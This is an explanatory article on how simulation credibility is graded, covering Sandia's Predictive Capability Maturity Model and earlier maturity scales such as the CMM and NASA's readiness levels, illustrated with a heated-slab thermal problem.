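# Credibility maturity frameworks: how the trustworthiness of simulations is scored, and whether AI world models could be scored the same way

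## What it means to score a simulation's credibility

A simulation is a computer calculation that predicts how a real system behaves, usually by solving equations numerically. Its credibility is the degree to which evidence justifies relying on it for a stated purpose. A credibility maturity framework is a table for grading that evidence. Each row, or element, covers one kind of work, such as checking the software or comparing predictions with experiments. An assessor grades each element on a short scale, from unsupported judgement to independently reviewed evidence. The best-known framework is the Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM), which Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, published in 2007.

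Such tables exist because nobody can run some of the tests that matter. For example, safety analysts want to know how hot the metal cladding around a reactor's fuel would get if the reactor lost its cooling water through a large break in a pipe. They cannot break a pipe on a working plant to find out, so they use computer codes to calculate the temperature. *Numerical studies of space filling designs* (2013) points out that analysts cannot check the reliability of those predictions directly, because plants do not supply suitable measurements. Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano (2007), in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation*, the report that introduced the PCMM, give the underground storage of nuclear waste and the safety of nuclear weapons as further examples.

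A manager who has to sign off on such a system will hear bad reasons for trusting the simulation, such as that it contains more detailed physics than its rivals or that a brilliant scientist produced it. Oberkampf and colleagues had heard both and rejected them, because detailed physics is only one of several things that make a prediction trustworthy, and no one person can handle all of a large analysis. A small problem is the easiest way to see what the manager should want to know instead.

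### A heated slab

*Formulation of the thermal problem* (Dowding, Pilch and Hills, 2007) sets a challenge problem for specialists in the field. Heat flows into one face of a slab of material, and a regulation limits the chance that the heated surface gets too hot. *A Bayesian Analysis of the Thermal Challenge Problem* (Liu, Bayarri and colleagues, 2006) specifies that the slab is 1.9 cm thick and starts at 25 °C, and that the probability of its surface exceeding 900 °C after 1,000 seconds must be below 0.01.

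The intended use of the simulation is the decision it will inform, here whether the slab meets the regulation. The quantity of interest is the predicted output that matters to that decision, here the surface temperature at 1,000 seconds. The model is a formula:

T = 25 + (qL/κ) × [κt/(ρL²) + 1/3 − S]

Here q is the rate of heating per unit area, L is the thickness, t is the time, κ is the material's conductivity, and ρ is the heat it stores per unit volume per degree. S is a sum of six terms that shrink over time. With the average material properties from the laboratory tests, the formula gives about 808 °C, and a manager who saw only that number might well sign off.

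Code verification means checking that software correctly implements its equations and algorithms. Most programs would cut the slab into thin layers and calculate the flow between them step by step instead of using a formula. A tester can compare such a program's output with the formula, then halve the thickness of the layers and see whether the error falls at the rate that theory predicts. If it doesn't, the program probably has a bug. Oberkampf and colleagues also include ordinary software practices, such as version control and regular retesting, in code verification.

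Solution verification estimates the error in one particular calculation, which can be large even when the software is correct. The exact solution for the slab has infinitely many terms in S, and the model keeps six. At 1,000 seconds this hardly matters, because the first term shifts the answer by about 2 °C and the rest are negligible. At time zero, the six-term formula puts the surface about 31 °C too high. Solution verification also covers human mistakes, since an analyst who handles hundreds of materials and thousands of fasteners will eventually enter something incorrectly.

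In engineering, validation means measuring how well a model's predictions agree with experiment, for an intended use. It comes after verification because, if the numerical error is unknown, a good match with experiment may only mean that two errors cancelled out. For the slab, the validation experiments used heating rates of up to 3,000 units, but the regulation concerns 3,500, so the prediction that matters is outside the tested range. Liu and colleagues also found from the laboratory data that the material's conductivity changes with temperature, whereas the formula treats it as constant, a flaw that greater numerical precision would not reveal.

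Uncertainty quantification means identifying the sources of uncertainty and calculating their effect on the prediction. Properties vary from slab to slab, so Liu and colleagues drew many random values for them and ran the formula on each. Between 6% and 8% of the results came out above 900 °C, depending on how much of the test data they used. Correcting for the model's bias, which they estimated from the experiments, lowered the figures to 2% and 4%, but the slab still failed. In *Thermal challenge problem*, Hills, Dowding and Swiler compared all the approaches specialists had taken. Every approach predicted failure, but the estimated probabilities differed by a factor of ten. The approaches agreed on failure partly because the limit is strict. If the regulation had allowed 5%, the slab would have failed without Liu and colleagues' bias correction and passed with it.

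### Random variation and lack of knowledge

Part of that disagreement comes from how people treat two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is real variation, such as the spread in conductivity from one slab to the next. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge. More testing reduces epistemic uncertainty, but only a change to the manufacturing process would reduce the variation between slabs.

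Whether uncertainty is aleatory (due to chance) or epistemic (due to lack of knowledge) depends on the question being asked. *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing* (Roy and Oberkampf, 2011) gives the example of a factory that makes parts nominally half a metre long. The length of any part the factory makes is a random variable, while the length of one specific unmeasured part is a fixed but unknown number. If only three parts have been measured, the distribution of lengths is also poorly known, so the uncertainty is a mixture of both kinds.

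Roy and Oberkampf represent lack of knowledge as a range, without treating any value in it as more likely than another. Liu and colleagues take the Bayesian approach and give every unknown a probability distribution. A manager can compare a single probability directly with a limit of 0.01. A range of probabilities is harder to use, but it does not hide how much of the answer depends on the analyst's beliefs.

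### Testing parts, testing wholes, and the PIRT

Because the full test can't be run, the evidence has to come from smaller tests. A separate-effects test isolates a component or a single physical process, for example by measuring the conductivity of a sample in a laboratory. An integral-effects test lets many processes act together, on the complete system or something close to it. Idaho National Laboratory's page *High Temperature Test Facility* describes a facility for such tests at Oregon State University, a quarter-scale model of a gas-cooled reactor used to study how such a reactor behaves as conditions change, for instance when it loses pressure.

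Oberkampf and colleagues credit a model tuned to separate-effects tests with more predictive capability than one tuned to integral-effects tests if the two match the data equally well. This seems right, because the first model derives the behaviour of the whole from knowledge of the parts, while the second was tuned to the behaviour it was supposed to predict.

To decide which tests to run, a team draws up a phenomena identification and ranking table (PIRT), which lists the physical effects that matter for the intended use. *UQ's Role in Modeling and Simulation Planning, Credibility and Assessment*, by Rider, Witkowski and Mousseau, explains how Sandia builds one. The team ranks each effect's importance as high, medium or low, by the consequences of modelling it wrongly. It then ranks the adequacy of the mathematics, the code and the validation. Colours show where adequacy falls short. For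 a high-importance effect, high adequacy is green, medium is yellow and low is red. For a medium-importance effect, low adequacy is yellow and anything better is green. Low-importance effects are always green.

This is the final table from a Sandia project on predicting when a metal plate fractures under a punch:

| Physical effect | Importance | Mathematics | Code | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
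| Large permanent deformation of metal | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Ductile failure of the material | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Contact | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Friction between punch and plate | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Boundary conditions (plate held fast) | Low | High | High | Low |
| Inertial loads | High | High | High | Medium |

At the start, the table had two red cells, both for validation. One was for ductile failure, which the project existed to study. The other was for the boundary conditions, because the model assumed that the plate could not slip in its clamp. After several experiments, the team inspected the plate, judged that it was not slipping, and lowered the importance of this effect from high to low, which turned the cell green. That is an odd way to record the finding under the project's own definition, because the inspection helped validate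 the assumption but did not show that slipping would not have mattered.

An effect's importance also depends on the output being predicted. In *Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM)*, a set of slides for Sandia's assessment meetings, Mullins, Beghini and colleagues (2018) tell teams to rank each effect by its importance to a specific quantity of interest. A PIRT for the slab's surface temperature may not suit the temperature at its centre.

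### Two meanings of "validated"

The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers took their definition of validation almost word for word from the US Department of Defense (DoD). All three define it as finding out how faithfully a model represents reality for its intended use, but they apply the definition very differently.

The engineering societies accept only experimental measurements as evidence of how the real world behaves. The DoD accepts a "referent", which its current instruction (DoD, 2024) defines as a codified body of knowledge about the thing modelled. Oberkampf and colleagues write that, in practice, the referent can be another computer code or expert opinion. *Are Training Models and Simulations Credible?* (Hall and Turner, 2025) describes a US Navy office that checks a simulation's outputs against test data, another simulation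 or what experts expect. The office gives a verdict on credibility however good or poor the validation data are.

The DoD's sense of validation is also wider in that it includes fitness for purpose. As Oberkampf and colleagues describe the department's usage, a "validated" model has a defined range of use and is accurate enough across that range. The department now formally separates the judgement of fitness as accreditation, the official certification that a simulation is acceptable for a specific purpose. But its definition of validation still refers to the specific intended use, so the two are easy to confuse.

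The wider sense is defensible because experiments alone can't be used to assess every simulation. Some military simulations, for example, model enemy weapons that no test range owns. DoD's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) allows expert review and comparison with more detailed models where live data are unavailable, but warns that the lack of live data may rule out accreditation. It also forbids validating a model with the data used to fit it.

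Agreement between models is much weaker evidence than agreement with nature. Two programs that both treat the slab's conductivity as constant would match each other almost perfectly and share the same error. A manager who hears only the word "validated" cannot tell which kind of agreement it refers to. Oberkampf and colleagues chose the narrow sense of the word for the PCMM because, in their experience, the wide one regularly caused misunderstanding between people presenting results and people using them.

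### Thoroughness, accuracy and adequacy

A score can cause the same confusion. Suppose an assessor gives a simulation 2 out of 3 for validation. The manager might take this to mean any of three separate things: that the team did careful work, that the predictions are close to the truth, or that they are close enough for the decision.

Thoroughness describes the work done to test a model, so a thorough validation can show that the model is poor. For example, a team could run excellent experiments on the slab, measure every uncertainty and discover that the model is off by 100 °C. That validation could still earn a high score, because the PCMM's higher levels for validation do not require closer agreement with experiment. Conversely, a careless calculation can be right by luck.

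A prediction's accuracy is naturally expressed as a number with a margin. Liu and colleagues give the example of 803 ± 76, with a stated chance, such as 80%, that the true value lies within that range. Adequacy compares that margin with what the decision requires. A margin of 76 degrees might be fine for choosing between two early designs but useless for certifying one that comes within 50 degrees of its limit.

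PCMM scores measure only thoroughness. Oberkampf and colleagues found that users commonly read a rising score as a sign of better predictions, and they warn against this. They expect accuracy usually to improve as scores rise, though not in proportion. In the slab example, a team that reports 808 °C from average properties and then samples the variation between slabs raises its score without making its model more accurate. The team does learn that several slabs in a hundred may overheat, which the manager needed to know.

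They deliberately leave adequacy out of the score, though they grant that it may matter most to the decision maker. They reason that accuracy requirements change with budgets, schedules and the decision maker's tolerance for risk, so a score that included those requirements would change even when the simulation hadn't. Credibility and adequacy also don't establish whether the engineered product is good. A model of the slab could be accurate and more than adequate, and the slab could still break the regulation.

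The scores are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distance between them. Finishing places in a race are also ordinal, since second place may be a hundredth of a second or a full minute behind first. In solution verification, an analyst might reach level 1 by rerunning a calculation on a finer grid to see whether the answer changes. Level 3 requires error estimates for every important output over the whole range of conditions, and independent analysts to reproduce the important runs. Nothing in the definitions makes the step from 0 to 1 worth as much as the step from 2 to 3. Relabelling the four levels 0, 1, 5 and 20 would lose no information, so an average of such scores has no clear meaning. Mullins and colleagues go further and tell Sandia's teams that a PCMM assessment is not "an absolute number or a score".

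## Maturity scales before 2007: software, hardware and the first simulation scales

Engineers were grading software companies and spacecraft hardware on ordered scales about twenty years before Sandia published the PCMM. In the 2000s several groups tried to make similar scales for simulations. The Sandia team tried to use this earlier work and wrote their own table partly because they found it hard to interpret.

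### The Capability Maturity Model

By 1986 the US government wanted a way to judge whether its software contractors were capable of the work. The Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University sponsored by the Department of Defense, began work on one that November. In September 1987 it released a brief description of a maturity scale, with a questionnaire, and by 1991 it had expanded these into the Capability Maturity Model for Software (CMM). *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) describes the revised model.

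Software projects often ran very late and cost double their budgets. Paulk and colleagues attribute this mainly to poor management, and cite a 1987 Defense Department task force in support. Badly run organisations sometimes produced excellent software through one team's exceptional effort, but a buyer could not count on a repeat unless the same people were free for the next project. A contractor's best past product was therefore a poor guide to its next one, so the scale grades how an organisation works.

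Watts Humphrey, the first director of the institute's software process programme, brought the idea from IBM. A team under Humphrey there had adapted it from a five-stage grid for quality management in Philip Crosby's 1979 book *Quality Is Free*. The CMM also has five levels:

| Level | Name | How the organisation works | What appraisers check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial | It improvises, and success depends on individuals | Nothing |
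| 2 | Repeatable | It manages projects well enough to repeat earlier successes on similar ones | Six areas, including requirements, planning, progress tracking and version control |
| 3 | Defined | It has one documented process, which each project adapts | Seven areas, including training and peer review |
| 4 | Managed | It measures its process and products and keeps both within numerical limits | Two areas: control of the process and of software quality |
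| 5 | Optimizing | It uses those measurements to keep improving | Three areas: preventing defects, adopting new technology and changing the process |

The 18 areas contain 52 goals. To reach a level, an organisation must meet every goal at that level and the levels below it, so level 3 requires meeting 37 goals. One goal of project planning, for instance, is to document estimates. An organisation would normally meet it with a written procedure for estimating program size using data from past projects. Without one, estimates can vary wildly because nobody notices that people are making different assumptions.

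Paulk and colleagues argue that organisations should not skip levels. A level 1 company can get some benefit from peer reviews, in which programmers check one another's work. But reviews are among the first things a badly managed project cuts when it falls behind, so the company needs level 2's project management before it can rely on level 3's reviews. Level 4's measurements likewise mean little across projects that all work differently. Moving from level 1 to level 2 takes several years, and each later step takes about two years.

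An appraisal has six steps. The organisers choose a team of experienced software professionals, and people at the site fill in the questionnaire. The team tallies the answers to decide what to investigate, then visits the site to interview staff and read documents. It writes up strengths and weaknesses, then draws up a profile showing the areas in which the organisation has met the goals. None of the steps involves testing the software the organisation sells.

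A company can commission an appraisal of itself to improve, or a government buyer can commission one of a bidder. The buyer's appraisal is closer to an audit because money depends on it. Paulk and colleagues warn that even two appraisals of the same type may disagree, since "the organisation" might mean a whole company, one site or one product line, and the appraisal team sees only a sample of projects. They also complain that people too often mistook the early questionnaire for the model itself.

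Very few organisations had reached levels 4 and 5 by 1993, so the institute defined those levels largely by analogy with other industries. Paulk and colleagues expected more mature organisations to finish closer to their target dates, with less variation between projects and at lower cost, but they did not promise that any given product would succeed. Researchers studied separately whether mature organisations write better software.

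The institute later replaced the CMM with Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI). Oberkampf and colleagues describe the version current when they wrote, which groups its areas under engineering, process management, project management and support. Two of the engineering areas are verification and validation, as software engineers define them. Verification means that selected pieces of work meet their specified requirements, and validation means that the product does its job where people will use it. Oberkampf and colleagues say these definitions proved of little use for simulation. For example, if the specification for the heated slab program requires the material's conductivity to be treated as constant, a program that does so passes verification no matter how wrong its temperatures are.

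A CMM level also applies to the organisation as a whole, so a level 5 company has the same rating whether the manager is asking about its slab calculation or its payroll system.

### Technology readiness levels

NASA's technology readiness levels grade a product. According to *System Development Planning via System Maturity Optimization*, Sadin and colleagues devised the scale with seven levels, and it later grew to nine. Mankins (1995), in *Technology Readiness Levels*, a short NASA white paper, defined all nine with examples:

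| Level | What people have shown |
|---|---|
| 1 | Scientists have observed and reported the basic principles |
| 2 | Someone has proposed a practical use, still without proof |
| 3 | Analysis and laboratory experiments confirm that the concept can work |
| 4 | The basic parts work together in a laboratory |
| 5 | The parts, with realistic supporting equipment, work in a realistic environment |
| 6 | A representative model or prototype of the system works in a relevant environment |
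| 7 | A prototype at or near full scale works in space |
| 8 | The actual system is complete and has passed its qualification tests |
| 9 | The actual system has worked on a mission |

Mankins illustrates level 5 with a new solar-cell material that promises higher efficiency, and the example extends easily to the definitions of levels 4 and 6. At level 4, engineers might wire a few cells to a regulator on a laboratory bench and show that together they deliver the expected power. For level 5, they make the material into a solar-array blanket, connect it to power supplies and a supporting structure, and run it in a vacuum chamber under artificial sunlight. For level 6, they need a working model of the whole array, again in a relevant environment.

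A chamber on the ground may be enough for that. But if the main doubt is whether the array will unfold properly without gravity, space is the only relevant environment and the model has to be tested there. Mankins applies this rule to a liquid droplet radiator, because whether it works depends on weightlessness, vacuum and heat together. The rule is expensive to follow, since a level 6 demonstration in space costs nearly as much as level 7.

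Mankins adds that the demonstration should succeed to count as level 6. If the array fails, it stays at its previous level, however well the engineers tested it. By contrast, a company that follows an exemplary process keeps its CMM level even if one of its products disappoints.

Other agencies adopted the scale, some with their own definitions, according to *Technology Readiness Levels* by GAO, the US government's auditor. Managers also use the levels to decide whether a project can move to its next stage. Shreve, Maddox and Porter (2009), in *Use of Modeling and Simulation in Software TRL Evaluations*, describe US Army command software that had to reach software level 6 before the preliminary design review of the larger system it belonged to. With such a target, a team knows in advance how much evidence the next decision will need.

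### Why the levels suited simulation codes badly

The levels work best for a physical object that engineers finish and then fly. Mankins includes some software, such as a control algorithm loaded onto the Hubble Space Telescope in orbit, but people who tried to apply the scale to software in general had difficulty.

Oberkampf and colleagues report that Smith (2004), at the Software Engineering Institute, examined how the levels apply to off-the-shelf software, including commercial and open-source products. Smith concluded that the levels would need significant changes before they were useful for judging how mature such software is. One difficulty is that a commercial program with thousands of customers has, in a sense, already reached level 9, even though it may not work inside the buyer's own system.

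NASA later wrote separate hardware and software descriptions for each level, which the National Academies' *Definitions for Technology Readiness Levels* reprints, but the problem remained. *Beyond Technology Readiness Levels for Software* (Blanchette, Albert and Garcia-Miller, 2010) reports on a US Army workshop that considered a dedicated scale for software. That scale fitted weapons with embedded software better than systems made almost entirely of software, such as business systems. Its early levels also mostly described the product, while its later ones leaned towards the process, so the grading criteria would have gradually shifted as a program moved up the scale.

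Simulation codes are harder still to rate. Bailey and Mitchell, in a set of reference definitions for Sandia, had described readiness levels as independent of the technology and listed modelling and simulation among the work the levels cover. In 2006 Sandia's weapon simulation office asked a small team to assign levels to the laboratory's own simulation tools. The team had to use nine levels because the hardware side did. Clay, Marburger and colleagues (2007) describe the work in *Modeling and Simulation Technology Readiness Levels*.

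Clay and colleagues first hoped to give each core capability a fixed level, but soon abandoned the idea because a code's readiness depends on the question it is used to answer. A program that predicts the slab's surface temperature well at moderate heating rates may be no use at the rate in the regulation, so no single level covers both cases. Readiness also depends on who runs the code. To illustrate this, they ask the reader to imagine handing a hammer, a chisel and a block of marble to Michelangelo and then to a chimpanzee. They refused to assume that the user is always an expert, because they thought expertise had a profound effect on predictions.

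Simulation codes also have no finished version. Developers keep adding features, some of them still research, and analysts keep finding new uses. This fits awkwardly with Mankins's rule for upgrades, under which a new engine for an existing launch vehicle does not get the vehicle's level 9 but starts again at the level it has reached itself. If managers applied that rule to a code that changes with every release, parts of the code would always be starting again.

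Clay and colleagues wrote new definitions, tested them in four field trials, and found that people could assign levels fairly reliably without spending much time on it. People disagreed about whether the levels were worth having, and some thought they would do more harm than good. Clay and colleagues argue that a single number loses critical information unless the evidence behind it is included. They recommend assigning readiness levels only alongside the PCMM, which was then in development at Sandia. Timothy Trucano worked on both projects, so this was not an independent endorsement of the PCMM, but the reasons for the recommendation are still sound.

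### The first scales for simulation

Harmon and Youngblood published a scale for simulations in 2003 and a fuller version in 2005. They started from the idea that validation produces only one thing, information about how accurate and adequate a simulation is. The quality of that information depends on whether it is correct, whether it is complete, and how confident people can be that it is correct for the intended use. As Oberkampf and colleagues describe the scheme, it grades five elements that feed into validation:

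- the conceptual model, meaning the description of what the simulation is supposed to represent
- the results of verifying intermediate products during development
- the referent, or standard of comparison
- the criteria for accepting the simulation
- the simulation's results

Each element gets one of six levels. At the first, nobody knows how mature it is, and at the second, the developer only asks to be trusted. At the third, the simulation represents the right things. At the fourth, it does the right things and is complete enough, and at the fifth, it is also accurate enough. At the sixth, the assessor is confident that the simulation is valid.

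Harmon and Youngblood used the Defense Department's wide sense of validation, as the word "enough" shows. If the regulator tightened the limit on overheating, a slab model at the fifth level could drop to the fourth even if the model and its evidence stayed the same. Another weakness is that the top level describes the assessor's state of mind.

Logan and Nitta, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, also published in 2003. They were concerned with certifying the nuclear stockpile, and proposed a "meter" for verification and another for validation. Oberkampf and colleagues call these 10-point scales but list eleven steps for one and twelve for the other, which leaves it unclear what number goes with what step. From lowest to highest, the steps are roughly these:

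| Verification meter | Validation meter |
|---|---|
| The code has a name | It runs for one time step |
| It has a new name | It runs to the end |
| It has a user's manual | People trust the result blindly |
| It is under version control | The team has tuned the results to match experiments |
| Testing against the basic suite has begun | The mesh is fine enough |
| 90% of the test suite is complete | The time steps are fine enough |
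| 90% of the code's elements pass | The models of components and subsystems are valid |
| 90% of the material models pass | Changing the inputs has the right general effect |
| 90% of the models of contact between parts pass | The models of the whole system are valid |
| 90% of the models that couple different physics pass | They remain valid in widely varying environments |
| The code is fully verified | Predictions succeed with little tuning |
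| | Model uncertainty is negligible and validation is complete |

The lower steps are partly a joke, but they fairly describe how many codes develop. They are odd as requirements, because a team shouldn't keep its "blind trust" as it moves up the scale. The order also matters, because the validation meter puts tuning to experiments before refining the mesh, the grid of small pieces into which the program divides an object. A team that tunes its model on a coarse mesh may only be cancelling numerical error, and the model will then stop matching the experiments when the team refines the mesh.

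The verification meter is a count, so if 90% of the material models pass their tests, two assessors should agree on that figure. But the meter would not show whether the remaining 10% includes the only material that matters for the decision.

### Tables at Sandia and NASA

At Sandia, meanwhile, Pilch and colleagues wrote a restricted-distribution report in 2004 on using simulation to look after the nuclear stockpile. It included a table, which Oberkampf and colleagues describe. The nine rows covered activities from the first request for a calculation, through solution verification and uncertainty quantification, to archiving. The four columns gave levels of formality suited to research, design support, helping to qualify a component, and qualifying a component mainly by simulation. Each cell listed the characteristics that activity should have at that level.

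*Measuring and Communicating Progress in Predictive Capability* (Pilch, 2006) presented an early form of the PCMM with six rows. Its columns ran from high risk tolerance, as in a scoping study, to high risk aversion, as in qualifying a weapon. The row for solution verification began with judgement alone, moved on to exploring how the answer changes with the mesh and estimating the numerical error, and ended with rigorous bounds on that error.

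These column labels let a manager look up how much work a kind of decision needs, but they also make that policy part of the scale. A laboratory that wanted rigorous error bounds even for design support would have to describe its design work as "highly risk averse". Pilch already described the table as measuring the maturity of the evidence, not the adequacy of the results, and the 2007 version replaced the risk labels with numbers.

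NASA had started on the same problem. Its chief engineer asked in 2006 for a credibility scale to go into a new agency standard on models and simulations. The standard's purpose was to make sure that people taking critical decisions, such as whether to launch the Space Shuttle, knew how far they could trust a simulation's results. The interim version, issued that year, offered two trial scales, called A2 and A3, each with the same four levels:

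| Level | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research | Credibility established for the basics of the model |
| 2 | Development | Credibility established for the simulation process |
| 3 | Production | Credibility tested for the current application |
| 4 | Rigorous | Credibility rigorously established for the current application |

A2 had seven elements: code verification, solution verification, validation, predictive capability, technical review, process control, and the qualifications of operators and analysts. A3 had fifteen elements in three groups, which assessed whether the simulation suits its intended use, whether its developers built it well, and whether analysts used it correctly.

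These level definitions are nearly circular. A manager who is told that a result's credibility has been "rigorously established" learns only that someone considers it credible. The six researchers at NASA's Langley centre who had drafted A2 later improved it. *Towards a Credibility Assessment of Models and Simulations*, by Blattnig, Green and colleagues, keeps the seven categories and four levels but defines each level separately for each category. Level 2 for validation, for example, requires the team to have compared a few aspects of the system with experiment and estimated the experimental error. Level 3 requires the comparison to cover most aspects and the team to estimate the simulation's uncertainty as well.

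They also cite psychological research suggesting that people can hold only five to nine judgements in mind, which is why they kept only categories in which a failure would be fatal however good the rest was. They chose an even number of levels so that a hesitant assessor could not settle on the middle one. A team that meets most of a level's conditions gets no partial credit. A chart shows the level a project needs beside the level it has achieved, so any gap is visible and the definitions can stay the same for every project.

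Blattnig and colleagues say that their scale rates the rigour of the work, that only the decision maker can judge credibility, and that a result such as 4.0 ± 0.1 is neither credible nor incredible by itself. They accept that sloppy work will sometimes produce a result closer to the truth than rigorous work does, but they expect a well-chosen scale to make such cases exceptions. This is a reasonable assumption, not a finding. NASA later adopted a very different scale in the final standard, which came from a team drawn from nine of its centres.

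The two groups influenced each other. Blattnig and colleagues say the PCMM particularly influenced their categories and levels, and the PCMM report discusses A2 and acknowledges comments from all six of them.

### Process or results

Oberkampf and colleagues tried to use the earlier approaches and concluded that their main shortcoming was poor interpretability. People could not tell clearly what a score meant or what to do with it. The term "interpretability" comes from Wang and Strong, who had asked a wide range of people who buy and use information what they value in it. Oberkampf and colleagues add that people dissatisfied with information may make little use of it, ignore it or misuse it, and that misuse could be disastrous.

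They trace the problem to earlier work's failure to settle whether a score describes the quality of the work or the quality of the results. This criticism fits the simulation scales much better than it fits the CMM, which plainly grades a process, or readiness levels, which plainly grade a product. The problem with those two is that neither was designed to grade a simulation. Among the simulation scales, A3 lists "numerical accuracy", a property of results, beside "development process maturity", a property of the organisation. Harmon and Youngblood call their subject the maturity of the validation process, but some of their levels rate the simulation itself.

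The validation meter is the clearest case. Any competent team with enough computing time can refine a mesh, but negligible model uncertainty is a result that work alone can't guarantee. However thoroughly a team tested the slab formula, its constant conductivity would keep it from the top of the meter. A manager who saw the middling score could not tell whether the team had tested too little or had tested thoroughly and found a flaw, and so would not know whether to ask for more testing or a better model.

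### What the PCMM kept and what it dropped

The PCMM kept the ordered levels that all these schemes share and, like the CMM, made its requirements cumulative, so a higher level includes everything below it. It applied this rule less strictly than the Langley team did, since the worked example in the PCMM report includes scores such as 0.5 and 1.5. The PCMM also kept target levels, so a project can set the level it needs for each element and compare it with the level it has reached. This serves the same purpose as the risk labels in Pilch's early table but doesn't tie the definitions to a particular kind of decision.

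It took the table, with a separate grade for each element, from the 2004 stockpile report and A2. Clay and colleagues had shown what a single number would leave out. It had four levels instead of the nine of the readiness scale and the ten or so of the meters. Clay and colleagues had also pointed out that assessors using a nine-level scale need a procedure that can reliably distinguish nine different amounts of evidence.

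The most important change in the PCMM was to grade one simulation effort for one intended use, rather than an organisation. The same code in the same laboratory can therefore score 3 for one decision and 1 for another. The PCMM also dropped the readiness levels' requirement that a test succeed, and Harmon and Youngblood's judgement of whether a simulation is accurate enough.

A2's rows for process control and for the qualifications of operators and analysts disappeared too. Technical review no longer had its own row but became part of the level definitions, where higher levels require more independent reviewers. Analysts' skill was covered only indirectly, through the checks for human error in solution verification. Those checks can catch a mistyped conductivity, but they are less likely to catch an analyst who chooses the wrong model and runs it correctly.

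## The Predictive Capability Maturity Model of 2007

Oberkampf and colleagues designed the PCMM for programs that solve the equations of physics numerically. It is a table with six rows, one for each element being assessed, and four columns, one for each maturity level. Each of the 24 cells holds a few descriptors, which are statements that must be true before the element reaches that level.

The levels follow the same pattern in every row. At level 0, the only evidence is judgement and experience. Level 1 requires some informal checking, and level 2 requires some formal checking. At level 3, the team has formally checked everything important, and independent reviewers have checked the work.

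| Element and question | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Representation and geometric fidelity:** which features are missing or simplified? | Little detail, chosen for convenience | Dimensions for the major parts, with much of the rest simplified | Accurate shapes for major parts and some minor ones | The object as built, down to gaps and fasteners |
| **Physics and material model fidelity:** how fundamental are the models, and how much tuning do they need? | Curve fits or unknown formulas | Some physics, tuned with data from related systems | Physics-based models of every important process, with considerable tuning and one-way coupling | Physics-based models throughout, with little tuning and two-way coupling |
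| **Code verification:** are bugs, weak algorithms or poor software practices corrupting the results? | Minimal testing | Managed software, regular tests, a few comparisons with exact solutions | Measured convergence rates for some algorithms, exact-solution tests for some features | The same for all important algorithms and features |
| **Solution verification:** are numerical or human errors corrupting the results? | Numerical errors unknown or large | Rough estimates of numerical effects; analysts check their own inputs | Errors estimated as small for some outputs; someone independent checks inputs and outputs | Errors small for all important outputs; independent analysts reproduce important runs |
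| **Model validation:** how carefully has the team measured accuracy? | Few comparisons with experiment, if any | Measured accuracy for less relevant cases; experimental uncertainty large or unknown | Measured accuracy for some key outputs; experimental uncertainty known for most separate-effects tests | Measured accuracy for all important outputs in relevant conditions; experimental uncertainty known for all tests |
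| **Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis:** how thoroughly has the team traced uncertainties through the model? | Single runs with fixed inputs | Both kinds of uncertainty mixed together; many strong assumptions | The two kinds kept apart; sensitivity measured for most inputs | Comprehensive treatment, including doubts about the model itself; no significant assumptions |

Every cell at level 2 also requires some peer review, which can be informal or internal. Level 3 requires independent review, for example by the customer or by people outside the organisation. However, the executive summary by Oberkampf and colleagues describes the level 2 reviewers as external, and their general definition of level 1 mentions an internal review group, though no level 1 cell requires one. A manager who sees a score of 2 should therefore ask who reviewed the work.

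### Detail and physics

Higher levels on the first row have become easier to reach as computers have improved. Pilch showed that Sandia's structural models grew from about 200 unknowns to more than 10 million in ten years. Some simulations don't model a physical shape. For an electrical circuit, the row instead covers the circuit diagram and the description of the components.

Pilch also gave an example of low physics fidelity. An analyst runs a blast test on a weapon, adjusts the model's overall stiffness and damping until the model matches the test, and then uses the model to predict how the weapon would respond to a blast in combat conditions. The two adjusted numbers stand in for physics that the model lacks, so there is little reason to expect them to stay right when conditions change. A better approach is to model the joints and the foam packing separately, test each model against its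 own experiments, and use the blast test as a check.

The physics row also covers coupling, or how one physical process affects another. With one-way coupling, heat might make a part expand without the expansion affecting the heat. With two-way coupling, the expansion could close a gap and change the heat flow, which would then change the expansion again.

These two rows mostly grade the model, while the other four mostly grade the work of testing it. A simple model therefore scores low even if its simplifications are harmless. The slab formula, for example, assumes that heat flows straight through from the heated face, which may be reasonable for a wide slab. Pilch's 2006 draft let a team reach the top column with a simpler representation if the team had used the most detailed one to justify it. The 2007 table has no such clause, though the accompanying text lets a team omit details too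 small to matter for the physics it has chosen to model. Dropping the clause seems a mistake, because a team that has shown that a detail doesn't matter has learned more than one that just included it.

### Numerical error and uncertainty

In solution verification, engineers can estimate the error in a program's results from the results themselves. Suppose a program gives the slab's surface temperature as 780, 800 and 805 °C on three grids, each twice as fine as the last. The first refinement changed the answer by 20 degrees and the second by 5, a quarter as much. If that pattern continues, all further refinements together would add 5 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …), or about 1.7 degrees, so the 805 is probably about 1.7 degrees too low. Engineers call this Richardson extrapolation. Level 2 requires this sort of numerical estimate as evidence.

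The same row covers human mistakes, and at level 2 somebody with some independence from the project has to check the inputs. Sandia National Laboratories' *Predictive Capability Maturity Model Demonstration for Cylindrical Cavity Coupling Using Gemma* (2023) describes a mistake of this kind. Gemma is a program that calculates how electromagnetic waves get into metal enclosures, and the team gathered evidence for all six elements on a simple test case, a hollow aluminium cylinder with a narrow slot in its side. After running the analysis, they noticed that the file defining the cylinder's shape had the wrong outer radius. The mistake changed the answer by less than 0.1%, but they could not have known that in advance.

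In the last row, level 0 is a single run, such as the one that gave 808 °C for the slab. At level 1, the team carries uncertain inputs through the model but does not distinguish random variation from lack of knowledge. At level 2, it keeps the two separate all the way to the result. At level 3, it also includes uncertainty about the model itself, such as whether conductivity is constant, and about any extrapolation beyond the tested conditions.

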